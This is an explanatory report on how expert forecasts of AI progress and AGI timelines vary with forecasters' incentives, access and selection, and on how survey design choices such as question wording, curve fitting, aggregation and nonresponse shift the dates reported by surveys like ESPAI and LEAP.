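# How expert forecasts of AI progress vary with conflicts of interest and direct experience

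## Why the source of a forecast matters

Governments, companies and research funders plan around forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and by when, even though the forecasters disagree by decades. Most of the public argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary, so a forecast date for it means little unless one knows which definition the forecaster used.

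In 2025 and 2026 the leaders of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models, gave dates for AGI that were only a few years off. Sam Altman of OpenAI told TIME in August 2026 that his company would have a system he considered AGI before the end of that year, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). Researchers gave much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their median year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. A panel of experts polled in spring 2026 gave a median of 2050 for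 AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

AI company leaders have something to sell, which is a reason to discount the dates they predict. But they also see new models before anyone else does, so there is reason to take their predictions more seriously too. Most of the difficulty in interpreting expert forecasts of AI comes from this combination of a conflict of interest and early access.

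### What a forecaster estimates, and from what position

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Its best form is a set of probabilities by year, because a single date hides a lot. The 2050 figure is a good example. The institute asked its panel for the chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80%. The panelists then gave a year on the assumption that this does happen: a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the year with even odds falls somewhere between those dates. (This treats the panel's medians as if they came from one person, which is only approximately right.)

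Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but he was giving the early end of a range. The median panelist, also giving the early end, could say that AGI might come in the 2030s.

A capability estimate is a judgement of what AI systems can do now, or will do by a near date. People can agree on what AI can do now and still have very different timelines. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought existing AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten of the staff expected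 AI to manage this by 2027, against 38% of the public.

A conflict of interest is a stake that could sway what a person believes or says about AI. The stake may be financial, such as salary, shares or research funding. It may be social, such as wanting colleagues' respect or having an old public prediction to defend. It may also be political, such as wanting governments to regulate AI or leave it alone. Academics have all these kinds of stakes too. A conflict of interest does not make a forecast wrong, or show that the forecaster has distorted it.

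Direct experience means building AI systems, testing them or using them for one's own job. It usually makes forecasts better informed, but it can also mislead. For example, work inside an AI company may be unusually easy to hand over to AI, in which case staff who generalise from their own work to the whole economy would expect too much.

### Two meanings of "cautious"

Commentators often call forecasts with late dates cautious, and they also use the word for people who worry a great deal about harm from AI. A person can expect a late date without worrying much about harm, or the reverse.

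Amodei expects powerful AI very soon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his public estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10–25%, and that of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and long Meta's chief AI scientist, as under 0.01%. LeCun is more cautious about dates. He said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, also thinks computers will need a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever do. But he is worried about a different harm, discrimination by systems already in use.

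Survey respondents also mix the two. In the 2023 survey that produced the 2047 date, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run impact of HLMI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

Worry about harm can even lead forecasters to state earlier dates. Someone who thinks governments are unprepared has a reason to stress the early end of the range, since preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too soon. Someone who hears only the date may attribute it to commercial hype.

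### Why the gap does not explain itself

Company staff might expect AGI much sooner than university researchers do for several reasons. Kersting's explanation is that businesses have made big investments which "have to pay off". In the same article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, gave another: people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies that use them. Anthropic's report on its own survey suggests a third, describing its staff as the people closest to the technology.

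All three could be right at once, because the same people tend to have a financial stake in AI, greater access to it and a prior belief in its importance. Anthropic's employees work for a company whose value depends heavily on what buyers and investors expect of future AI. They also get larger budgets for AI tools than most workers and often try models before release, as IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作* notes. Many of them presumably chose to work there because they already thought AI would matter a great deal.

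It helps to write the gap as a sum. Let R be the researchers' median date and C the company staff's earlier one. Then

R − C = I + K + S + Q

where each term is a number of years, positive if it makes the staff's date earlier relative to the researchers'.

- **I, the incentive effect,** is the part that comes from the two groups' different stakes.
- **K, the knowledge effect,** comes from what each group has seen and learned, including direct experience.
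- **S, the selection effect,** comes from who joined each group, and so from what its members believed beforehand.
- **Q, the question effect,** comes from differences in the wording of the question or in the definition of the milestone.

The gap between two medians has no natural division into parts, so a procedure has to define each term. It starts with the researchers' median date, R. Asking them the staff's question changes the median by Q. Replacing them with people who believe what the staff believed before they were hired changes it by a further S. Giving these people the staff's access to models adds K, and then giving them the staff's pay, shares and colleagues adds I. The median is now C, so the four changes must add up to the whole gap between R and C. The size of each change can depend on the order of the steps. For instance, someone who already expects rapid progress may be more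 impressed by a strong new model than a sceptic would be, so K can depend on whether S came before it.

A survey shows only the two ends of this chain. There are four unknowns and one equation.

In this invented example, the median forecast is 2032 among engineers at a company and 2047 among university researchers. Each column below accounts for the full 15-year gap.

| Part of the gap (years) | Mostly money | Mostly knowledge | Mostly wording and prior belief |
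|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive effect | 10 | −2 | 1 |
| Knowledge effect | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Selection effect | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Question effect | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If money explains most of the gap, an outsider should add ten years back to the engineers' date, making it 2042. If knowledge explains most of it, the outsider should move their own forecast much closer to the engineers' date. The −2 in that column means that the engineers' stake makes them sound less excited than they are, perhaps because they fear regulation or looking foolish. Without that stake, they would have said 2030. In the last column, the researchers would have said 2040 if asked the engineers' question, so almost half of the gap comes from the two groups answering different questions. Most of the rest is a difference in outlook that predates their jobs, and the gap doesn't show whose outlook is better.

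The question effect in that column is well within what real surveys produce. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same milestone can move the median by 10 to 15 years. Changing the milestone moves it much further. In the 2023 survey, the median for full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be fully automated, was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. Forecasters may also differ in whether they are dating the first system with a given ability, its wide use, or its effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

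Forecasts can also differ widely for reasons with no obvious link to money. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50% before the talks began, compared with 5% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the likely reasons: the audience chose to come and was a different population, the wording was slightly different, attendees picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. The study does not estimate how much each reason contributed, and two medians are not enough to work it out.

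### Biased beliefs and biased reports

Incentives can bias either what forecasters say or what they believe. An engineer might tell investors to expect AGI in 2032 while privately expecting it in 2040. Another might sincerely expect it in 2032 because, after working for years among optimistic colleagues and owning a lot of company stock, she scrutinizes good news less than bad news.

Anonymity can help correct a biased report because the forecaster no longer has an audience to impress. Rewarding accuracy can also help. Neither does much to correct a biased belief, because the second engineer would give the same answer in private and willingly bet on it.

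Critics who call companies' forecasts "marketing" are usually alleging that the forecasts misstate what the companies believe. The companies' spending is some evidence against the crudest version of this claim, that nobody inside believes the forecasts. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure by 2025, which they would be unlikely to do if that were true. But the spending doesn't show that the belief is sound. The firms that spend the most also tend to forecast the earliest dates, so the forecasts and the investments reinforce each other, and a firm may spend mainly because it fears that a rival will get there first.

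Public statements by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, show how hard it is to tell what a forecaster believes from what he says publicly. In May 2026 he closed a Google event by saying that humanity stood in the foothills of the singularity, a term for the era of transformation that advanced AI would bring. He wanted to be "authentic about what I'm thinking with AGI", he told Semafor in *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*. He also said that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" and that he used them partly to make governments and economists prepare, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a person can choose provocative words for a view he sincerely holds. His admission concerned his wording, not the date he forecast for AGI, which was then around 2030.

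### What evidence could separate the parts

One approach is to compare people who differ in only one respect. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to handle at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, against 28% of those who had never tried it, according to TecnoAndroid's report on the Anthropic survey. Among Anthropic's staff the figure was 96%, far higher than among even the regular users. Part of the gap between users and non-users arises because enthusiasts are more likely to take up the tools in the first place. Comparisons within a single company hold more things constant. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. These people have fairly similar stakes and access, so much of their disagreement must come from prior belief or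 judgement.

A group's median forecast can move just because different people answered, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out, but a change in one person's forecast is free of this selection effect. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away (about 2030–2035) and in October 2026 that it was two to three years away (about 2028–2029), according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He had the same job throughout, so a change of employer cannot explain the shift. New knowledge is the natural explanation, but his company's stake in AI may also have grown over those months. Forecasters who revise in both directions are more informative, because an incentive that always pushes the same way would not produce that pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his dates later during 2025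 and then earlier in 2026.

Experiments could isolate some of these effects much more cleanly. Researchers could assign question wordings at random to measure the question effect, or give a random half of a panel early access to an unreleased model and then ask everyone for a new timeline. Paying randomly chosen forecasters for accuracy would show how much forecasters adjust their stated dates to make an impression. But researchers can't assign careers at random, so they would still have to estimate the selection effect and any slow drift in sincere belief from comparisons.

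Finally, forecasts can be scored against events. In 2022, a group of AI experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters, people selected for their strong record on earlier questions, expected 2035. It happened in July 2025, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* notes. Such a score doesn't show why one group was closer. A group with a strong incentive to name early dates will look wise whenever progress is fast, even if it based its forecasts on nothing else. An early AGI forecast also attracts money and talent, so unlike a weather forecast, it may help make itself true.

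## How expert opinion on timelines is collected

The 2047 date for HLMI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts calculated the date from many respondents' answers, and other reasonable ways of asking the question or combining the answers would have moved it by a decade or more.

### What the respondents answer

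To recruit respondents for its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, everyone whose contact details it could find, according to its *FAQ* on methods. The two earlier rounds covered two venues. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid giving people with strong views about AI risk a special reason to take part or stay away. AI Impacts pays respondents and sends many reminders. Before each survey, test respondents work through the questions while saying aloud what they think each one means.

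Each respondent then gets a random selection of the questions. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which lets AI Impacts cover more topics without making the survey longer. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 HLMI date was based on answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL date on answers from 774.

Both questions include an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Someone who thinks machines could replace every accountant by 2040, but firms will keep accountants until 2060, should base their answer on 2040. Respondents should also ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

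Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a single date. In the fixed-probabilities version, half of the respondents say how many years it will take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years version, the other half say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the last period is 50 years instead of 40. Respondents keep the same version throughout the survey.

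### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts draws a curve through each person's three points, starting at zero on the day of the survey and climbing towards 100%. The curve gives a probability for every year and makes answers to the two versions easier to combine.

The curves come from a family called the gamma distribution. The probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

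where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent, a program looks for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers. It measures closeness by taking the difference between the stated and fitted probability at each point, squaring it, and adding up the three squares.

Suppose a respondent gives the median answers from the fixed-probabilities version of the 2023 survey: a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma distribution with shape k = 1.5 and scale θ = 16.9 years closely matches these answers, giving 10%, 50% and 88%.

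Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found a respondent who had given a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The curve had cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. Squared differences treat this as a minor error because the two probabilities are only about 10 percentage points apart.

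These distortions matter to anyone studying individual answers, but the overall date barely changed when Adamczewski switched to flexible curves that pass through all three points.

### From many curves to one date

How analysts combine the curves matters much more. AI Impacts averages all respondents' probabilities for each year to produce a single curve, then finds the year in which that curve reaches 50%. Analysts could instead take the median of the respondents' own 50% dates.

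Here is an invented survey with two respondents.

| Chance of HLMI by | Respondent A | Respondent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | 6% | 28% |
| 2045 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2065 | 99% | 25% | 62% |
| 2105 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The average curve reaches 50% in 2045. A's curve reaches 50% in 2035 and B's in 2105, so the median of their dates, halfway between the two, is 2070. The same answers give dates 25 years apart, depending on how one combines them. The average curve gives the earlier date because A's probability is close to 100% by 2045, which offsets B's low probability.

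Now add a third respondent, C, who gives 25% by 2065 and 50% by 2085. The average curve reaches 50% in about 2065. The median date is C's, 2085, and it would stay at 2085 if A's date were 2030 or 2080. (With an odd number of respondents, taking the middle probability for each year leads to the same date as taking the middle year. With only two, the middle probability is just the average.)

Averaging the years themselves doesn't work because a few respondents give enormous numbers. In 2023, the mean number of years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 1,310, while the median was 20. For full automation of labor, the mean was about 784,000 years.

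Averaging probabilities can also produce strangely late dates for high probabilities. Adamczewski found that respondents' estimates of the chance of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 clustered near zero and near 100%. If more than a fifth of respondents stay near zero, the average can't reach 80%, however sure everyone else is. The average curve for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski preferred taking medians and pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2047 headline and the 2073 date therefore come from the same survey. Adamczewski had moderate confidence in the pooling but "very low" confidence that taking medians was an improvement, and called the average a reasonable option.

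Individual experts' forecasts varied widely around either date. In the pooled results, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than a 60% chance.

### The dates since 2016

The table lists the years in which AI Impacts' average curves reached 50%.

| Survey round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
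| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave the 2022 survey's forecast for HLMI as 37 years, or 2059, while the later journal article by Grace and colleagues gives 2060.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the last row come from a report on the results by Portfolio, a Hungarian news site. Respondents answered before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so 2042 is probably later than the date researchers would give now.

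The researchers' estimate of the time until HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts asked almost identical questions just before and about a year after ChatGPT launched. The expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and that of FAOL moved 48 years earlier.

Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less over the same period. ESPAI also covers 39 of these, such as folding laundry or coding a payment website from scratch. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average. Some of the difference is arithmetic, since a task expected in eight years can't move 13 years closer. But it also suggests that researchers moved their forecasts for the distant milestones more than their task forecasts alone would require.

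Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved slightly earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. It is hard to think of an event that would bring the automation of all tasks closer but push back the automation of all jobs, so the change in FAOL dates may have more to do with how respondents handle the question than with what they think of AI.

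The method of combining answers also affects the results of the older rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers for FAOL in 2016 as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The 50% answer corresponds to 2116, two decades before the date in the table, though the version of the question may explain part of the difference.

### How wording moves the answers

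AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to the fixed-probabilities or fixed-years version, so the two groups should hold much the same views. Yet in 2023 the 50% date for HLMI was 2040 (17 years away) in the fixed-probabilities version and 2057 (34 years away) in the fixed-years version. Grace and colleagues also found later dates with the fixed-years version in 2016 and 2022.

The raw answers for a single job show how inconsistent the two halves of the respondents were. AI Impacts asked one half for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, and about 85% named 2043 or earlier. If the other half, who were asked for the probability by 2043, held the same views, most of them should have answered well above 50%, but their median answer was exactly 50%.

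One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities version forces sceptics to name a date. Someone who suspects that HLMI may never come can write 5% next to "40 years", but has no natural answer when asked when it will be 90% likely. The list of years may also suggest to respondents which dates are sensible. Both explanations are guesses, and there may be other reasons.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger, about 70 years in 2023, and harder to justify. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what job they could not do. Respondents may not think of a job as a bundle of tasks. The FAOL question also has a different lead-up, in which respondents estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then try to think of one of the last occupations that machines could take over.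 Thinking about a job that is so hard to automate probably leads respondents to give a later date. Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

They also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and projecting the same rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, while the direct questions gave 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

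A writer who wants an early or a late date can therefore find one in the same survey. Adamczewski found that the earlier date, for HLMI, has circulated far more widely than the later one, for FAOL.

### What a gap between groups can mean

Suppose one survey asks company engineers for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and another asks professors for the probability that it is reached by a given year. Judging by ESPAI, the engineers' date could be 17 years earlier even if the two groups had identical views. The question effect, Q in the sum for the gap between groups, would then be 17 years, and money, knowledge and selection would explain none of the gap. If one group also thinks about tasks and the other about occupations, Q could be several decades.

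Comparisons within one survey are much safer, because random assignment spreads the versions across all groups. Small groups can still end up with an uneven mix. If 24 company researchers answer the HLMI question and 16 of them get the fixed-probabilities version instead of the expected 12, their date would come out too early by very roughly (16/24 − 12/24) × 17, or about 3 years. An analyst can avoid this error by comparing only people who answered the same version.

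But the size of the gap would still be uncertain. Suppose that when the survey fixes the probabilities and asks for years, company researchers expect HLMI in 8 years and academics in 18, a gap of 10 years. If fixing the years and asking for probabilities doubles both groups' horizons, as it did for the full sample in 2023, the forecasts become 16 and 36 years, and the gap becomes 20. Neither version is a better measure of what respondents really think, since many of them may have had no settled date in mind before they were asked.

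The order of the groups is more reliable than the size of the gap between them. In this example, the company researchers expect HLMI sooner whichever version they get. ESPAI has some real differences of this kind. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who took it in North America.

Changes over time are also fairly trustworthy when the questions stay the same. The drop between 2022 and 2023 appears even among only the people who answered the fixed-probabilities version. The longer of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was still below the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

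### LEAP's repeated panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey round. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which gave the 2050 median for AGI, instead surveys the same group of 339 experts in monthly waves. Changes in its forecasts over time are therefore largely unaffected by differences in who responds, although people dropping out could still distort the trend.

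The institute looked for prominent people policymakers would be likely to consult, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They include highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, key technical staff at frontier AI companies and influential policy specialists from non-governmental organisations. This brings in people ESPAI would miss, since economists and policy specialists seldom publish at AI conferences. But the selection relies on the institute's judgement of who is prominent, whereas anyone can check who published at a given venue.

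LEAP also includes superforecasters and members of the public. Grace and colleagues note that their own respondents, who are experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill. Superforecasters have shown that skill, mostly on questions unrelated to AI, and presumably few of them have careers that depend on AI. When superforecasters disagree with the AI experts, the difference could reflect forecasting habits, knowledge of AI or a stake in it. The public sample gives a baseline from people without special knowledge.

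The institute will be able to compare many of LEAP's forecasts with what actually happens. For example, experts estimated that people will use generative AI in 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public estimated 10%, according to Portfolio. By contrast, ESPAI's question about HLMI may not have an answer for decades.

The institute also wanted a forecast of the overall pace of AI progress, which no statistic measures, so it wrote three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but transforms little. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between them.

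### A share of votes reported as a probability

When the institute announced the first results in *Introducing LEAP*, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, leaving 49% for the moderate one. A reader objected in the comments that this misreported the question. The institute had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress. The institute then corrected its description.

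Asking in this way lets the institute score the forecasts. Nobody can measure whether progress has been "rapid", but the institute can count how many panelists think so and score the forecasts against that count. However, an expected share of votes is a different quantity from a probability.

Let p be a panelist's probability that AI progress by 2030 will really fit the rapid scenario. Let a be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it does, and b the share that would choose it anyway if it doesn't. The share that the panelist should expect is

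a × p + b × (1 − p)

Let p be a panelist's probability of a rapid world, a the share of the panel they think would choose "rapid" in that world, and b the share they think would choose it in any other. If the whole panel always judged correctly, a would be 100%, b would be zero, and the expected share choosing "rapid" would equal p. Real panels disagree, so the same expected share can imply different values of p. If a panelist answers 23% and thinks a is 80% and b is 20%, p is only 5%. If they instead think a is 60% and b is 5%, p is about 33%.

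The 23% could reflect a much lower or a much higher probability of rapid progress, and it isn't possible to tell which from the published average. To find out, the institute would have to ask panelists for that probability directly, or ask how they expect their colleagues to vote in each scenario.

This also complicates comparisons between groups, because people with very different views of AI can give the same answer. An engineer at an AI company might be almost sure of rapid progress but give a low number because he expects most academics on the panel to deny it when it happens. An economist who thinks rapid progress is unlikely might give the same number because she expects the engineers to overstate progress.

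LEAP's AGI question also relies on the panel's later judgement, but the answer is a probability. It is the probability of a verdict by the panel, not of AGI itself.

### Public statements and interviews

Survey respondents all forecast the same milestone, whereas people making public statements choose their own milestone, definition, audience and timing, and can omit a probability. In September 2026, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. His hint is too vague to score for accuracy, and because he made it during a product launch, it is hard to tell whether it was a forecast or a sales pitch.

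One advantage of public statements over anonymous surveys is that everyone knows who made them. Outsiders can look up the speaker's job and investments, compare the statement with the speaker's earlier ones, and hold the speaker accountable for it. ESPAI and LEAP mostly report results for groups, so readers can't do this for individual respondents.

Interviews are especially good at bringing out the reasons behind experts' forecasts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviews were semi-structured, with planned topics and room for follow-up questions. Most participants described AI agents getting better at coding and mathematics and gradually turning from assistants into developers that build AI on their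 own. They disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

A survey that asked only for dates would have recorded the disagreement but missed the shared path. An interviewer can also ask which milestone someone is dating, which removes some of the question effect. But with only 25 interviewees, a handful of different participants could change the balance of opinion. Interviewees also aren't anonymous to the interviewer, so those who work at a company may be careful about what they say about it.

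A filmed interview is closer to a public statement than an unfilmed one. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released filmed conversations with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, mainly about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade says the group is unrepresentative. It found people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and safety teams are overrepresented. It has so far released 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed.

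## Who is invited and who answers

An expert survey reflects only the views of people who were invited and replied. The list from which organisers choose whom to invite is called the sampling frame. If the people who reply hold different views from those who don't, the result has nonresponse bias. The choice of sampling frame and nonresponse bias can each shift a survey's forecast date by years, even if no expert's views change.

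### Who gets onto the list

ESPAI chooses whom to invite from a list of published authors. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues took about 21,800 names from papers published the year before at six AI venues, and found email addresses for 92% of them. Expanding from the two original venues to six made little difference to the answers. Authors at the original two gave a forecast date for HLMI within about three months of the date given by everyone else. For FAOL the difference was about six years, which is small for an event that respondents placed 93 years away.

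But all six venues are academic, so this comparison can't show what people who don't publish think. Frontier AI companies have published less and less at these venues in recent years. According to Portfolio, the survey team therefore thinks the companies' researchers are probably underweighted in the 2024 results. An engineer who trains unreleased models and isn't allowed to write about them will not get an invitation.

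Panels that recruit in other ways also contain few company staff. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts. Of the 227 who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. Experts could qualify by having worked on AI risk for two years or by having produced three substantive works, and 85% had produced three such works. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited through a conference on safe and ethical AI and the researchers' own contacts, and acknowledges that it had too few industry researchers given their influence. LEAP is unusual in seeking out company staff.

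All of these lists also leave out people who never entered the field because they expected little from it. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. This applies to professors as well as company engineers, so an academic sample isn't a neutral baseline for judging optimism at companies.

### One questionnaire, four groups

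For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent the same short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The first had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many participants were critical of large claims about progress. The second had attended conferences on AGI and was committed to pursuing it. The third was a Greek association of published AI researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

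Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. HLMI here meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is an easier definition to meet than ESPAI's. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
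| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined 50% date is 2040, although three of the four groups gave dates of 2048 or later. The AGI conference-goers made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, so they pulled the combined date towards their own. The first two groups probably replied so readily because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences they came from, whereas most of the Greek researchers had presumably never heard of Müller or Bostrom.

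The groups differed much more in outlook than in when they expected HLMI. Among the AGI conference-goers, 46% named whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software) as a promising route to HLMI, while none of the most cited authors did. On average, the AGI group gave a 24% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly, against 8% from the most cited authors. The years by which the two groups gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving were only ten years apart, less than the 17-year gap that changing the form of the question produced in ESPAI. With as few as 26 replies in a group, some of the ten-year gap may be due to chance.

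Median forecasts also depend on how a survey counts people who answered "never". Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their medians. For the 90% date, there were 28 of them, about one reply in six. Counting them as very late dates would move the median from 2075 to a later year, at about the 60th percentile of the remaining answers. ESPAI keeps such answers, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues entered them as 100 million years.

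Earlier polls suggest that the choice of conference can matter far more than it did here. Müller and Bostrom report that 123 participants at a 2006 meeting for the field's 50th anniversary voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave even odds of AI doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The questions differ, but wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

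### How many people reply

Response rates in surveys of AI researchers are low, and ESPAI's fell in its latest round. The table includes two other surveys that Grace and colleagues describe.

| Survey | Invited or targeted | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
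| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The 2023 response rate leaves out 1,607 addresses that didn't work. Including them would lower it to 14%. In 2024, AI Impacts analysed only 1,580 of the replies because it had invited the other respondents by mistake.

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) ran a survey 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI, but only 4% of the researchers they contacted replied, according to AI Impacts. AI Impacts, which was defending its own survey at the time, also found no sign that they had tried to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. More replies reduce random error, but they don't correct for any differences between those who reply and those who don't.

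Whether a 15% response rate is good depends on the comparison. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A critic of the 2023 survey pointed out that leading medical journals ask for at least 60%.

A little algebra shows how much the rate matters. Let r be the share of people who reply, A the average answer of those who reply and B the average answer that the others would have given. The true average is rA + (1 − r)B, so the survey's error is

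A − (rA + (1 − r)B) = (1 − r)(A − B)

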